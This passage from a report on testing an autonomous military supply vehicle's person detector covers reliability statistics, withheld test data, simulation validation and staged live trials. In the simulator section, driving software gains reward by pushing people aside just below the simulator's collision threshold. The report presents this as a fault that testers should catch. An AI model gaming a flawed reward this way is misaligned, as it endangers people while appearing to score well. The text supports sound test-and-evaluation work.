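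Friendly forces also change the mix. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other static targets, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. Testers would have learned little about hitting a moving lorry from successful drops on buildings, however many they made.

### Trial days resemble each other

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. Suppose a certain kind of dust storm comes on one day in 1,000, and the detector misses one person in ten while it lasts. Averaged over all days, the vehicle fails once in 10,000 encounters, ten times the allowed rate. But a 300-day trial has a 74% chance of containing no such storm, and the vehicle would pass with a perfect record. For failures that depend on the weather, the army has effectively run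 300 trials, one for each day, rather than 300,000. Those 300 days without a failure only rule out bad days that are more common than one in 100.

Weather is one link between trials, and *Physical AI* lists shared equipment, shared operators and continuous running as others. Video frames from a single encounter are even more closely linked, so a contractor who reports 300,000 correct frames may have filmed for little more than eight hours at ten frames a second.

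Doubt about independence can make a very long clean run less convincing than a shorter one. Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify when unsure that outcomes were independent. As clean results accumulated, this confidence rose for a while, then fell towards zero. A very long clean run might mean either that the software is good or that conditions stayed easy throughout. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied a similar problem with a model in which a failure changes the chance that the next test fails. The army can reduce this doubt by spreading the encounters over more seasons, routes and crews, even if that means fewer encounters each day.

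### Updates restart the count

Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the army retrains the detector every month, each version encounters about 30,000 people. By counting failures, testers could therefore show at best that a version's failure rate is below one in 10,000, which is ten times the required limit. The Department of Defense describes test results for software that keeps learning in service as only a snapshot.

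Fixing a fault also changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could do any amount of harm, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without failures. A developer who finds and corrects the cause of the single failure in 200,000 encounters has probably improved the vehicle, but cannot simply delete the failure and keep the other 199,999 results.

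The Department of Defense recommends plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough. Progress slows, however, because testing finds the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one command and control system in which running the software for nearly 12 times as long improved its reliability less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao and colleagues accept such failure trends for planning but reject them as a basis for safety decisions.

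### Rates too low to test

Civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this requirement as reasonable because it still leaves a chance of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer such a failure in 30 years. But by the 3/p rule, showing that an aircraft meets it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same figure, in runs, for a program that must fail no more than once in a billion runs.

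In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in the same year. An observer who knows only that a program has run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of lasting as long again. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already watched a billion, so nobody could find out by running the software that it is this reliable, even if it is.

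The supply vehicle's main target is much easier to demonstrate. If each vehicle is on the road for ten hours a day, one failure in 100,000 encounters is one in 20,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability. Testing can reach that level, at great expense. The unloading target of one failure in a million would require three million unloadings without a failure. At two per vehicle per day, that would take the fleet 205 years. The army has to support that target with something other than counting trials, such as a mechanical brake lock that engineers can analyse.

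### Starting from other evidence

Bayesian methods let testers combine trial results with what they knew beforehand. Testers start by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate. Together these probabilities are called a prior, and testers update them as results come in. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, though, and when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on it.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to self-driving cars, asks for much less. The assessor states only how confident he is that the system has met its engineering goal, a failure rate well below the required limit. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give. After a clean run, the worst prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at the goal and all the doubt just above the limit. If θ is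 the initial confidence, g the goal and p the limit, the confidence after n clean trials is at least:

θ(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the developer aimed for one failure in a million, against the required one in 100,000.

| Confidence before the trial that the vehicle meets its goal | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

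A strong case made before the trial can save more than 200 days, while a weak one makes the trial longer than the simple formula requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The simple formula requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is initially 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is initially 10% confident.

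The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for an assessor who has only a developer's record to go on. After n successes in n similar projects, the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). It takes eight successes to reach 90%, and hardly any developer can have fielded eight similar learned detectors and shown that each met such a target. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the case on a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by conventional means. That seems more realistic, though the confidence then applies to the whole vehicle, not to its detector.

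A single failure greatly increases the amount of testing this method requires. In one of the car examples, one death raised the distance needed to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian calculation that starts with no preference among failure rates. Salako and Muhammad separated missed dangers from false alarms and considered an assessor who allowed that one of the two might be practically impossible. After a single failure, no amount of failure-free running could restore that assessor's confidence to 95%. When they pooled the two types, enough failure-free running appeared able to restore it. The supply vehicle's logs should therefore record whether it failed to brake or braked unnecessarily.

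Conservative Bayesian methods also let an assessor give some credit for evidence from earlier versions. In the car example, suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs to drive about 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, because there is a 20% chance, in the assessor's view, that the update made the car worse.

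### Simulation and human drivers

A simulator can produce rare events on demand. With importance sampling, engineers generate difficult scenes far more often than they really occur, then reduce the weight of each result to correct for the oversampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) lists automated driving and aircraft collision avoidance among its uses. On numerical test problems, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of failure rates down to one in 100,000 from fairly small samples.

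Concentrating trials on the conditions where the detector fails can greatly reduce the number needed. If every miss happens in thick dust at dusk, and such scenes make up one encounter in 1,000, the detector can miss one person in 100 there and still meet the overall target. Testers need only 299 of these scenes without a miss to show that. But they also have to know how common the scenes are, and that the detector never misses anyone elsewhere. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses the same division for ordinary programs, with mathematical proof covering everything outside the difficult region. Nobody can yet offer such a proof for the supply vehicle's detector on real roads. Engineers must also check separately that simulated dust affects the detector as real dust does.

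Comparison with people helps the army choose an acceptable failure rate, but it does not reduce the number of trials needed to show that a system meets it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from an international car safety standard, in which automatic brakes may not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers get the human figure by dividing the total distance driven by the number of collisions. They still have to drive far enough to show that the brakes match it.

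Showing that a machine is slightly better than people is harder still. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which estimated that it would take about five billion miles of driving to show a 20% lower rate of road deaths. At that lower rate, about 43 fatal accidents would happen over that distance. Small comparisons prove little in either direction, because a difference such as 14 successes in 20 trials against 12 in 20 may be due to chance.

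Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the published ways of shortening road tests for cars. Several looked promising, but all had substantial gaps, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Two layers tested separately

Testing each safeguard separately saves by far the most trials. Suppose a stop device with its own sensor backs up the detector. The detector misses at most one person in 1,000, and the stop device fails at most once in 100 times it is needed. If they fail independently, both fail together in at most one encounter in 100,000. Testers need 2,995 clean trials of the detector and 299 of the stop device, about 3,300 in all instead of 300,000.

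Each set of trials has up to a 5% chance of passing a layer that is worse than its limit, so the army can be at least 90% confident that both layers meet their limits. If it wants 95%, it can test each layer to 97.5%, which takes about 4,060 trials. These figures are cautious if only the combined rate matters, because a pair of layers that failed together too often would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of passing both sets of trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace confidence limits for products of failure rates to Buehler's 1957 work.

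These figures assume that the detector and the stop device fail independently. Suppose instead that thick dust causes a tenth of the detector's misses and also blinds the stop device. In 10,000 encounters, the detector misses ten people. Both layers fail for one of them because of dust, and the stop device works for nearly all of the other nine. The vehicle therefore fails about once in 9,200 encounters, so the stop device cuts failures about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. The fleet has a failure every nine days instead of every 100.

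*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, describes the general case. If q is the chance that a shared cause defeats both layers, and q₁ and q₂ are their chances of failing otherwise, the combined chance of failure is:

q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂

The product of two small numbers is much smaller than either, so even a small q can account for most failures. In the dust example, it accounts for 92% of them. A stop device that never failed in clear air would improve the vehicle only from one failure in 9,200 encounters to one in 10,000. Besides weather, shared causes include a common power supply, network, mounting or maintenance procedure.

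Testing each layer by itself cannot reveal a shared cause of failure. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours. Suppose two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. Testers who ran the system for a year would most likely see no joint failure and might assume that the versions fail independently, which would make their calculated joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are difficult for every version, and the same reason applies equally to sensors.

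The army could instead test how the stop device performs when the detector has missed someone. It would need 299 such cases without a failure. If the detector misses one person in 1,000 encounters, testers would need about 299,000 encounters to collect those cases, which is almost exactly the number they hoped to avoid. They can reduce this number by creating conditions they suspect could make both devices fail, such as by blowing dust at both sensors at once. This is well worth doing, but it only covers shared causes that somebody has thought of.

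### What testers can claim

Suppose the whole fleet completes 30 days of trials in June and has 30,000 encounters with people without a failure. The testers can report with 95% confidence that this software version fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, on this route and in conditions like those of the trial. They should also report how many encounters took place at night, in dust and with people lying down, and how often a safety driver took over. The Military Aviation Authority wants an aircraft's safety case to include the uncertainty in any such estimate of risk, and a ground vehicle's safety case should include it too.

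They cannot report that the vehicle meets its requirement of one failure in 100,000 encounters, because the trial included only a tenth of the encounters needed to show that. They also cannot report that it fails once in 10,000 encounters, because that is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. The result does not extend to January, to another road, to the next software version or to an enemy who has studied the detector.

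A commander will probably want to know how much longer a fleet will run without a failure. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no other evidence, the chance of lasting a further period is the failure-free time so far divided by the sum of that time and the further period. After 30 days without a failure, the fleet has a 50% chance of lasting another 30 days and an 8% chance of lasting another year. After 300 days without a failure, the chance of lasting another year is only 45%.

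## Testing the model on data and in simulation

With only 1,000 encounters a day, the supply fleet could run for a long time before anyone discovered that its detector can't recognise someone under a camouflage net. Testers can run the detector on 100,000 stored images in an afternoon, and they can use a simulator to stage accidents that would be too dangerous to stage on a road. These tests can show that the vehicle is unsafe quickly and without putting anyone at risk, but passing them doesn't establish that it is safe.

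### Four sets of data

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI divides a model's data into four sets.

| Data set | What it is for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | The developer, but testers must have access |
| Validation | The developer checks how learning is going and adjusts the settings | The developer, but testers must have access |
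| Test | Developer and testers assess the trained model | Both |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model will perform in service | The operational testers only |

Developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). They often split the rest into equal parts, train a model on all but one part, check it on the remaining part, and repeat until they have used every part for checking. A developer with 500,000 images might set aside 100,000 and split the other 400,000 into five parts, training on 320,000 images and checking on 80,000 in each round. When the results stop improving, the developer trains a final model on all 400,000 and scores it on the 100,000 test images.

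Testers withhold the last set because a developer who has access to it will end up fitting the model to it, even without meaning to. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the detector, each of which misses 5% of people, and scores them all on the same 1,000 images of people. The average version would miss 50. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best-scoring version would typically miss only about 37, by chance. A developer who chose that version would report a miss rate of 3.7% in good faith, but on new images it would still miss about 5%.

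A withheld set also becomes less useful each time testers report detailed results, because the developer learns something from them. The manual says the independent set should grow over time, and requires the programme manager to set up a "trusted agent" with the test organisations to help build and maintain the test data.

Withholding test images from the developer does not help if they come from the same source as the training images. The AI guidebook allows developers to take the independent test set from the original pool, but if hardly anyone in that pool is lying down, the test set will have the same gap as the training set. The manual goes further and calls for realistic scenarios, some faulty inputs, and examples unlike the training data. Its ban on sharing instances between the two sets is weak protection, since two video frames a tenth of a second apart count as different instances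 but are almost identical. The army would do better to film its own test images, on roads and days that the developer never used.

The data needs checking as well as the model. The Department of Defense lists wrong labels, deliberate tampering and unbalanced examples among the faults to look for. A model trained on too many pictures of giraffes may report giraffes where there are none, an error the guidebook calls "giraffing". If nearly every tanker in the training images has a soldier beside it, the supply vehicle's detector could learn to report a soldier at every tanker.

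Developers may fill gaps in their data with synthetic images, such as computer-drawn soldiers lying in the road. The guidebook advises testers to compare the statistics of real and synthetic images and to check whether the model performs differently on the two. For example, a detector might find 99% of the drawn soldiers but only 60% of the photographed ones because it has mostly learned to recognise drawings.

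### What 99% accuracy can hide

Suppose testers show an early version of the detector 100,000 withheld images, and 10,000 of them have a person in the vehicle's path. A confusion matrix sorts the results into right and wrong answers of each kind:

| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the path | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Nobody in the path | 700 | 89,300 | 90,000 |

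Testers calculate three main measures from it:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (9,700 + 89,300) ÷ 100,000 = 99%.
- Precision is the share of reported people who are really there: 9,700 ÷ 10,400 = 93%.
- Recall is the share of real people whom the detector finds: 9,700 ÷ 10,000 = 97%.

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures for protecting a soldier on the road. A detector that never reported anybody would score 90% on these images, because 90% of them have nobody in the path. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

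Recall of 97% sounds respectable too, until testers break it down by condition.

| Condition of the person | Images | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking in the open | 9,000 | 45 | 99.5% |
| Crouching | 600 | 45 | 92.5% |
| Lying down | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Under camouflage | 200 | 110 | 45% |

People lying down or under camouflage make up 4% of the people in the images but 70% of the people the detector misses. No army should use this detector on a shared road, and testers can establish this from the images, without driving a vehicle. A good result would have been less conclusive, because 200 images are too few to show that misses are rare.

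The miss rate on single images doesn't show how often the detector would miss a person throughout an encounter. At ten frames a second, the detector has ten chances to detect a person in the one second the vehicle has to react. If those chances were independent, it would miss someone lying down in all ten frames only about once in 1,000 times. But a person who is hard to see in the first frame looks much the same in the tenth, so the true rate could be anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in two, the miss rate for a single frame. Testers need whole video sequences to measure it.

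Precision depends on how often people appear in the images. In this test, one image in ten has a person in it, but on a real road it might be one in 1,000. In 100,000 images from that road, the same detector would find 97 of the 100 people and raise about 777 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 93% to 11%. A supervisor who gets eight false alarms for every person detected will soon stop trusting the detector's alarms.

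The detector gives each possible person a score and reports those above a threshold, so developers can trade misses for false alarms by changing the threshold. Lowering it might halve the misses to 150 and triple the false alarms to 2,100. Accuracy would then fall from 99% to just under 98%, and the F1 score, a common measure that treats precision and recall as equally important, from 0.95 to 0.90. The detector that misses twice as many people therefore scores better on both measures. The Department of Defense wants testers to verify that the chosen measures reflect what matters to the people who will use the system, which usually means asking them.

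### Searching for weak spots

Breaking results down one condition at a time can miss failures that need two conditions at once, such as a wet poncho in dust. Combinatorial testing deals with this by covering combinations systematically. Four conditions with three values each give 81 combinations, but nine are enough to include every possible pair:

| Light | Posture | Clothing | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
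| Day | Standing | Uniform | Clear |
| Day | Crouching | Wet poncho | Rain |
| Day | Lying | Camouflage net | Dust |
| Dusk | Standing | Wet poncho | Dust |
| Dusk | Crouching | Camouflage net | Clear |
| Dusk | Lying | Uniform | Rain |
| Night | Standing | Camouflage net | Rain |
| Night | Crouching | Uniform | Dust |
| Night | Lying | Wet poncho | Clear |

Each row needs hundreds of images, because a learned detector can find one soldier in a wet poncho and miss the next. One test per row might be enough for hand-written software. The nine rows also leave out some combinations of three conditions, such as someone lying down in a wet poncho at dusk. Testers would need 27 rows to cover them all.

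Testers use boundary search to find the point where performance changes sharply. Suppose they want to find, to the nearest half-metre, the visibility between 10 and 50 metres at which the detector starts to fail. That range contains 80 half-metre steps, but by testing the midpoint and discarding half of the remaining range each time, they can find the boundary in seven tests. A boundary at 32 metres would be alarming, because the supply vehicle's operating envelope goes down to 30. Halving the range works only if there is a single boundary, and a learned detector may have several pockets of failure. The Department of Defense recommends automated tools that search simulations for such regions, partly so that live testers know where to concentrate.

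Outlier search finds results far from the rest so that an engineer can study them, such as the one simulated run in 10,000 in which the vehicle passes 30 centimetres from a person instead of 2 metres. This is especially useful for learned models because, as the Department of Defense notes, extreme errors are not unusual and a small change in input can cause a large change in output.

In negative testing, testers supply invalid or unexpected inputs, and fuzz testing generates such inputs at random. For the supply vehicle, these could be a frozen image, a distance reading below zero or messages that arrive in the wrong order. Testers need to check how the whole vehicle responds. If a failed camera sends a black image, a detector that reports no people is correct about the image, but the driving software could then treat the road as empty. The software should instead slow the vehicle and alert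 the supervisor.

Testers can also degrade good images in steps, by adding blur, dirt on the lens or a low sun, and record how quickly recall falls. If recall falls gradually, the vehicle has a chance to detect the problem and slow down, which it may not have if recall falls suddenly. Deception needs separate tests. The Department of Defense requires realistic survivability testing to include attempts to fool the model in use and to corrupt the data it learns from. Passing these tests shows only that the model resisted tricks its testers knew, and an enemy has good reason to invent others.

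Labelling images is slow, and differential testing partly avoids it. Testers run two detectors on the same unlabelled images and check only the images on which the detectors disagree. If they disagree on 2,000 images out of a million, people can check those in a few days. The method cannot reveal a person whom both detectors miss, and such shared misses are likely if both detectors learned from similar images.

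Mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined range, but so far it has been limited to narrower questions. The AI guidebook cites a 2018 tool, Neurify, that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons, and warns that proofs about exact numbers may not hold for the rounded ones that computers use. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can describe mathematically what every soldier looks like. Engineers might prove that slightly brightening a particular image will never make the detector lose the soldier in it, but they can't prove that the detector finds every soldier.

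All these methods depend on test data that resemble the place of use. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and whether combinations of features found in the operating environment also appear in the test data. A survey of the supply road might find 40 pairs of conditions, such as night with dust. If the test set contains 34 of them, it covers 85%, and the testers know which six to film next. The percentage only covers features that somebody listed. If the list includes dust but not its colour, test data with grey dust would count as covering a road with red dust.

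### From pure software to real vehicles

A constructive simulation runs entirely in software, with simulated people and machines, and can often run faster than real time. If 100 copies of the supply vehicle's software each ran 20 times faster than real time and met five people per simulated hour, they would have 240,000 encounters a day. They would complete the 300,000 encounters in 30 hours, compared with 300 days for the real fleet. The Department of Defense points out that some decision software works properly only in real time. At that speed, the same encounters would take 25 days.

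Engineers can replace parts of the simulation with real ones as the design matures. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's own computer receives simulated camera and range signals, which reveals delays and overloads that would not appear on a faster office computer. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated machines. For example, a supervisor might watch four simulated vehicles and decide which to stop.

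A live, virtual and constructive test combines all three. A real supply vehicle could drive along an empty track while software inserts simulated soldiers into its camera feed and a supervisor in another building monitors it and three simulated vehicles. Because the soldiers are simulated, nobody is hit if the vehicle fails to brake.

The F-35 fighter's official operational test used simulation. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, credits the Joint Simulation Environment with allowing realistic scenarios against dense threats that testers could not stage in open air, and calls the simulator's development critical to an adequate test. This is good evidence that simulation can cover conditions a test range can't. However, the F-35 has a human pilot, and its results do not establish how well a simulator can represent a learned detector.

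GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, wants Pentagon test policy to require repeated testing that includes digital twins, which are simulations that engineers keep matched to a real system. It also wants testers involved in acquisition strategies. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### Deciding whether to believe a simulator

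Before anyone relies on a simulator, engineers verify that it does what its designers intended and validate that it resembles the real world closely enough. An official then accredits it for one intended use. A simulator accredited for estimating delivery times by day would have to be accredited again before testers used it to study people lying down at night, even if its roads and vehicles stayed the same.

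Validation usually means running the same scenarios live and in simulation, then comparing the results. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. The supply vehicle, for example, has to start reacting to a person at least 26 metres away. Suppose it starts at an average of 45 metres both on the track and in the simulator, but the spread, measured as the standard deviation, is 5 metres on the track and 2 in the simulator. If the distances follow a bell curve, the real vehicle reacts too late about once in 14,000 encounters, while the simulated one practically never does. The simulator therefore can't be used to estimate how often the vehicle hits people, even though its average is right. A learned system's errors often don't follow a bell curve, so the real vehicle could react too late even more often.

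Live trials will cover only a small part of what testers want to simulate. The Department of Defense cautions that validation methods cannot show that a simulator is accurate in conditions with no live data, where the system may behave quite differently. A simulator that matches track results in light and moderate dust may still be wrong about thick dust. The guidebook suggests building simulators at several levels of detail and using the detailed ones to check the fast ones, though this could be a long and expensive project. The autonomy guidebook also favours government-owned simulators, which keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. Both documents warn that the government may need to buy rights to the vehicle's software before using it in a simulator.

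### How simulators mislead

Software that learns by trial and reward may exploit a fault in its simulator. For example, suppose the supply vehicle's simulator records a collision only above 1 metre per second. Driving software that gains points for quick deliveries and loses them for collisions could learn to push people aside at 0.9 metres per second and still score highly. Testers can catch this by watching recordings of the highest-scoring runs and by repeating those runs in a second simulator that different engineers built.

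A simulation that leaves out real-world clutter is a problem for testing any learned component. A simulated road may have no plastic bags, tyre marks or smoke, and its dust may be an even grey haze, whereas real dust swirls behind the vehicle in front. The detector will then probably find people more easily and raise fewer false alarms than it would on the real road. The Department of Defense considers it particularly dangerous when a simulation lacks features without anyone knowing, because learned models can be sensitive to details that people think are irrelevant.

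One partial remedy is domain randomisation, in which software varies the light, weather, terrain and sensor noise across thousands of runs. A vehicle that copes with all these conditions is less likely to depend on one quirk of the simulator. But someone has to set realistic ranges for them, and the software can't vary a feature that nobody modelled.

Timing errors in a simulator are easy to overlook. If the simulator delivers each camera image 0.2 seconds sooner than the real camera does, a vehicle travelling at 8 metres per second reacts 1.6 metres earlier in simulation than in reality. That error is most of the 2-metre gap the vehicle has to leave in front of a person.

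The model in the simulator may also differ from the one in the vehicle, because developers often prune or otherwise compress a model to fit a smaller computer. If compression makes the detector in the confusion table miss 20 more of the 200 people lying down, recall for that group falls from 50% to 40%, but overall recall falls only from 97% to 96.8%, which could be mistaken for rounding. The manual requires evaluators to consider the effects of compression or conversion. Testers should therefore repeat the full breakdown with the compressed model on the vehicle's own computer.

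Because of these faults, the Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement for it. Simulation is most trustworthy when it produces a failure, because testers can check on a track whether the failure is real. A million simulated encounters without a failure are much harder to check.

### The gap for generative AI and reinforcement learning

The manual does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, which composes text, images or plans. In July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still gave the manual's original date of 9 December 2024 and recorded no changes, so the exclusion still applied then. The AI guidebook also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to future editions. The manual does tell testers to plan for "hallucinations", the invented content that generative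 AI is known for producing.

Meanwhile the armed forces have adopted generative AI on a large scale. The Pentagon's generative AI portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI of all kinds by February. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October, examined some of them, including uses of agentic AI, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself.

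In August the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Security tests are necessary, but they mainly check whether a system leaks data or lets intruders in. A secure model can still give a mechanic the wrong instructions for releasing a brake. The US standards agency NIST has announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This data resembles the independent test set, which matters even more for generative models because they may have been trained on any published test.

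Other common tests include sets of questions with known answers, attempts by testers to provoke harmful output, and practice tasks for agents in a closed computer environment. None of them yields a simple confusion table, because a request can have many acceptable answers and the model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the supply vehicle's supervisor types orders such as "take the fuel to the base, but avoid the bridge", and a language model turns them into routes. Testers could write 500 orders, phrase each in four ways and run each version ten times, then use an ordinary program to check whether any of the 20,000 routes crosses the bridge. If the model got one phrasing wrong once in 50 attempts on average, ten runs would have an 18% chance of revealing the error, and 100 runs an 87% chance. Summaries of road conditions would be harder to test, because a person,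 or another model that itself needs checking, has to compare each one with the original reports.

For reinforcement learning, the AI guidebook recommends using the reward to measure performance, because any better measure would also make a better reward. This is reasonable advice for developers but risky for testers, because the vehicle that pushes people aside at 0.9 metres per second earns a nearly perfect reward. Only a separate measure, such as the closest distance to any person, would reveal the problem. Testers also need an equivalent of the withheld images. They could withhold whole scenarios, with roads and patterns of human behaviour that were not used in training.

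A programme that uses either kind of AI today has to put such tests into its own plan, and reviewers have no AI-specific operational test procedure to hold it to. More guidance may be slow to arrive. The Pentagon's chief AI office is responsible for issuing guidance on testing AI, and its Responsible AI Division was set up to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, as officials told GAO. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, a month after a new Pentagon strategy made speed the priority.

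## Live trials and operational testing

A braking failure in a live trial can injure people, unlike one in simulation. The supply vehicle weighs 4 tonnes empty and 8 tonnes fully loaded, and live trials bring it near drivers, range staff and eventually soldiers. Testers therefore try to expose unexpected behaviour early, while the vehicle is lightly loaded, slow and far from people.

### From a buggy to a real delivery

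The fully loaded vehicle at its top speed of 8 metres per second has about 1,300 times the kinetic energy of a 100-kilogram buggy moving at 2 metres per second. It is therefore much safer to discover a software fault that causes swerving on the buggy. Later steps add speed, load, darkness and people, preferably one at a time, because if something goes wrong after two changes, engineers have to work out which one caused it.

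Each step needs entry criteria, which the vehicle must meet before the step begins, and stop criteria, which halt it. With invented figures, the army's plan might look like this:

| Step | Start when | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| The software drives a small buggy among dummies in an empty yard | The software has passed its image and simulator tests, and the stop button has worked 50 times in a row | The buggy moves without a command or leaves the marked area |
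| The real vehicle drives unloaded at 2 metres per second on a closed track, with a safety driver | The buggy has met 300 dummies without a failure | The vehicle stops less than 2 metres from a dummy |
| Testers raise the speed to 4, 6 and 8 metres per second, then add the load | The vehicle has met 300 dummies without a failure at the previous setting | It stops too close, or needs 10% more braking distance than engineers predicted |
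| Testers add darkness, dust and dummies lying down | The vehicle has passed by day at full speed and full load | It stops too close, or does not slow down when dust cuts visibility |
| The driver gets out, and a supervisor watches from a hut | The vehicle has met 3,000 dummies in dust and darkness without a failure, and the remote stop works over a poor radio link | The link drops and the vehicle keeps going, or anyone walks onto the track |
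| Briefed soldiers stand in its path at 1 metre per second, with the driver back aboard | The vehicle has made no unexplained movement while driving empty | The driver has to brake, or a soldier leaves his agreed position |
| A logistics unit makes real deliveries, with a driver aboard | The unit has had its normal training, and a named officer has accepted the risk | Anyone is hurt, or the vehicle passes within 1 metre of someone |

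The test team should write down both sets of criteria before the first run, because once 40 people have travelled to a range, few of them want to hear that the vehicle isn't ready.

Most of these steps are quick, because a team that sets up a dummy every two minutes can run 300 encounters in a ten-hour day. Completing 300 encounters without a failure only rules out a failure rate above one in 100, but that is enough when the worst likely outcome is a broken dummy.

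The final step needs much stronger evidence. Testing with 3,000 dummies rules out a failure rate above one in 1,000. If a safety driver catches nine in ten of the remaining failures, one vehicle that meets 50 people a day could still have up to a 14% chance of an uncaught failure over a month. Many such failures would be near misses, but a commander might still reasonably ask for tests with 30,000 dummies first. Those tests would lower that maximum to about 1.5% and take one vehicle 100 days.

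A safety driver also gives less protection than one might expect. The vehicle has to start braking early enough to stop 2 metres from a person. A driver who waits to see whether it does, then takes a second to react, uses up some or all of that gap. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle stops 1 metre from the person. At 2 metres per second, it stops just as it touches the person, and at 8 metres per second, fully loaded, it hits the person at nearly 5 metres per second. The plan therefore uses dummies for every fast run on the track. On the real route, the driver has to brake at the first doubt, even if that spoils the measurement.

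The team can add some realism by shifting the vehicle's planned path in software, so that it treats a soldier standing 4 metres to one side as if he were straight ahead. If the vehicle fails to brake, it drives past him. But he appears at an unusual angle to the camera, so these runs can't replace tests with dummies.

When the vehicle meets a stop criterion, the team has to find the cause and decide how many steps to repeat. If the team changes the brake settings, it might repeat only the runs that involve hard braking. If it retrains the detector, it should start again from the tests on stored images.

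Testers should also cause failures on purpose while nobody is within the system's reach. They might crash the main computer, fill its memory or cut the radio link halfway through a turn. The Department of Defense calls this failure path testing, and wants testers to check that the system reports the error and either recovers or loses functions gradually. It also recommends repeating these tests after each change to the code.

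### What a surrogate can show

The buggy is a surrogate platform, a stand-in that carries the software under test. For aircraft, the Department of Defense suggests moving from simulation to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, and finally to the aircraft the software is meant for. Even a foam hobby aircraft can give the software real flight data. If engineers know how a surrogate handles, they can be fairly sure that any odd behaviour comes from the new software.

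A surrogate only tests what it has in common with the final machine. If the buggy's camera is 1 metre above the ground and the vehicle's is at 2.5 metres, someone lying in the road will look quite different in the two cameras' images. The buggy also has no high bumper that could hide a kneeling soldier. Army Recognition, a defence news site, reported that engineers tested the core autonomy software for General Atomics' YFQ-42A jet extensively on an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger. Those flights could hardly have revealed the fault in the new jet's own autopilot that caused the crash in April 2026.

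### The uncrewed combat aircraft trials

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme has two jets, the YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Ground tests began in May 2025, and the YFQ-42A first flew a few months later. The YFQ-44A first flew in October, according to Air Force Times. Since then the Air Force has introduced one or two new risks at a time in testing.

| Event | What it tested | What it did not test |
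|---|---|---|
| First flights, 2025 | Whether each aircraft could take off, fly and land | Weapons, or work with crewed fighters |
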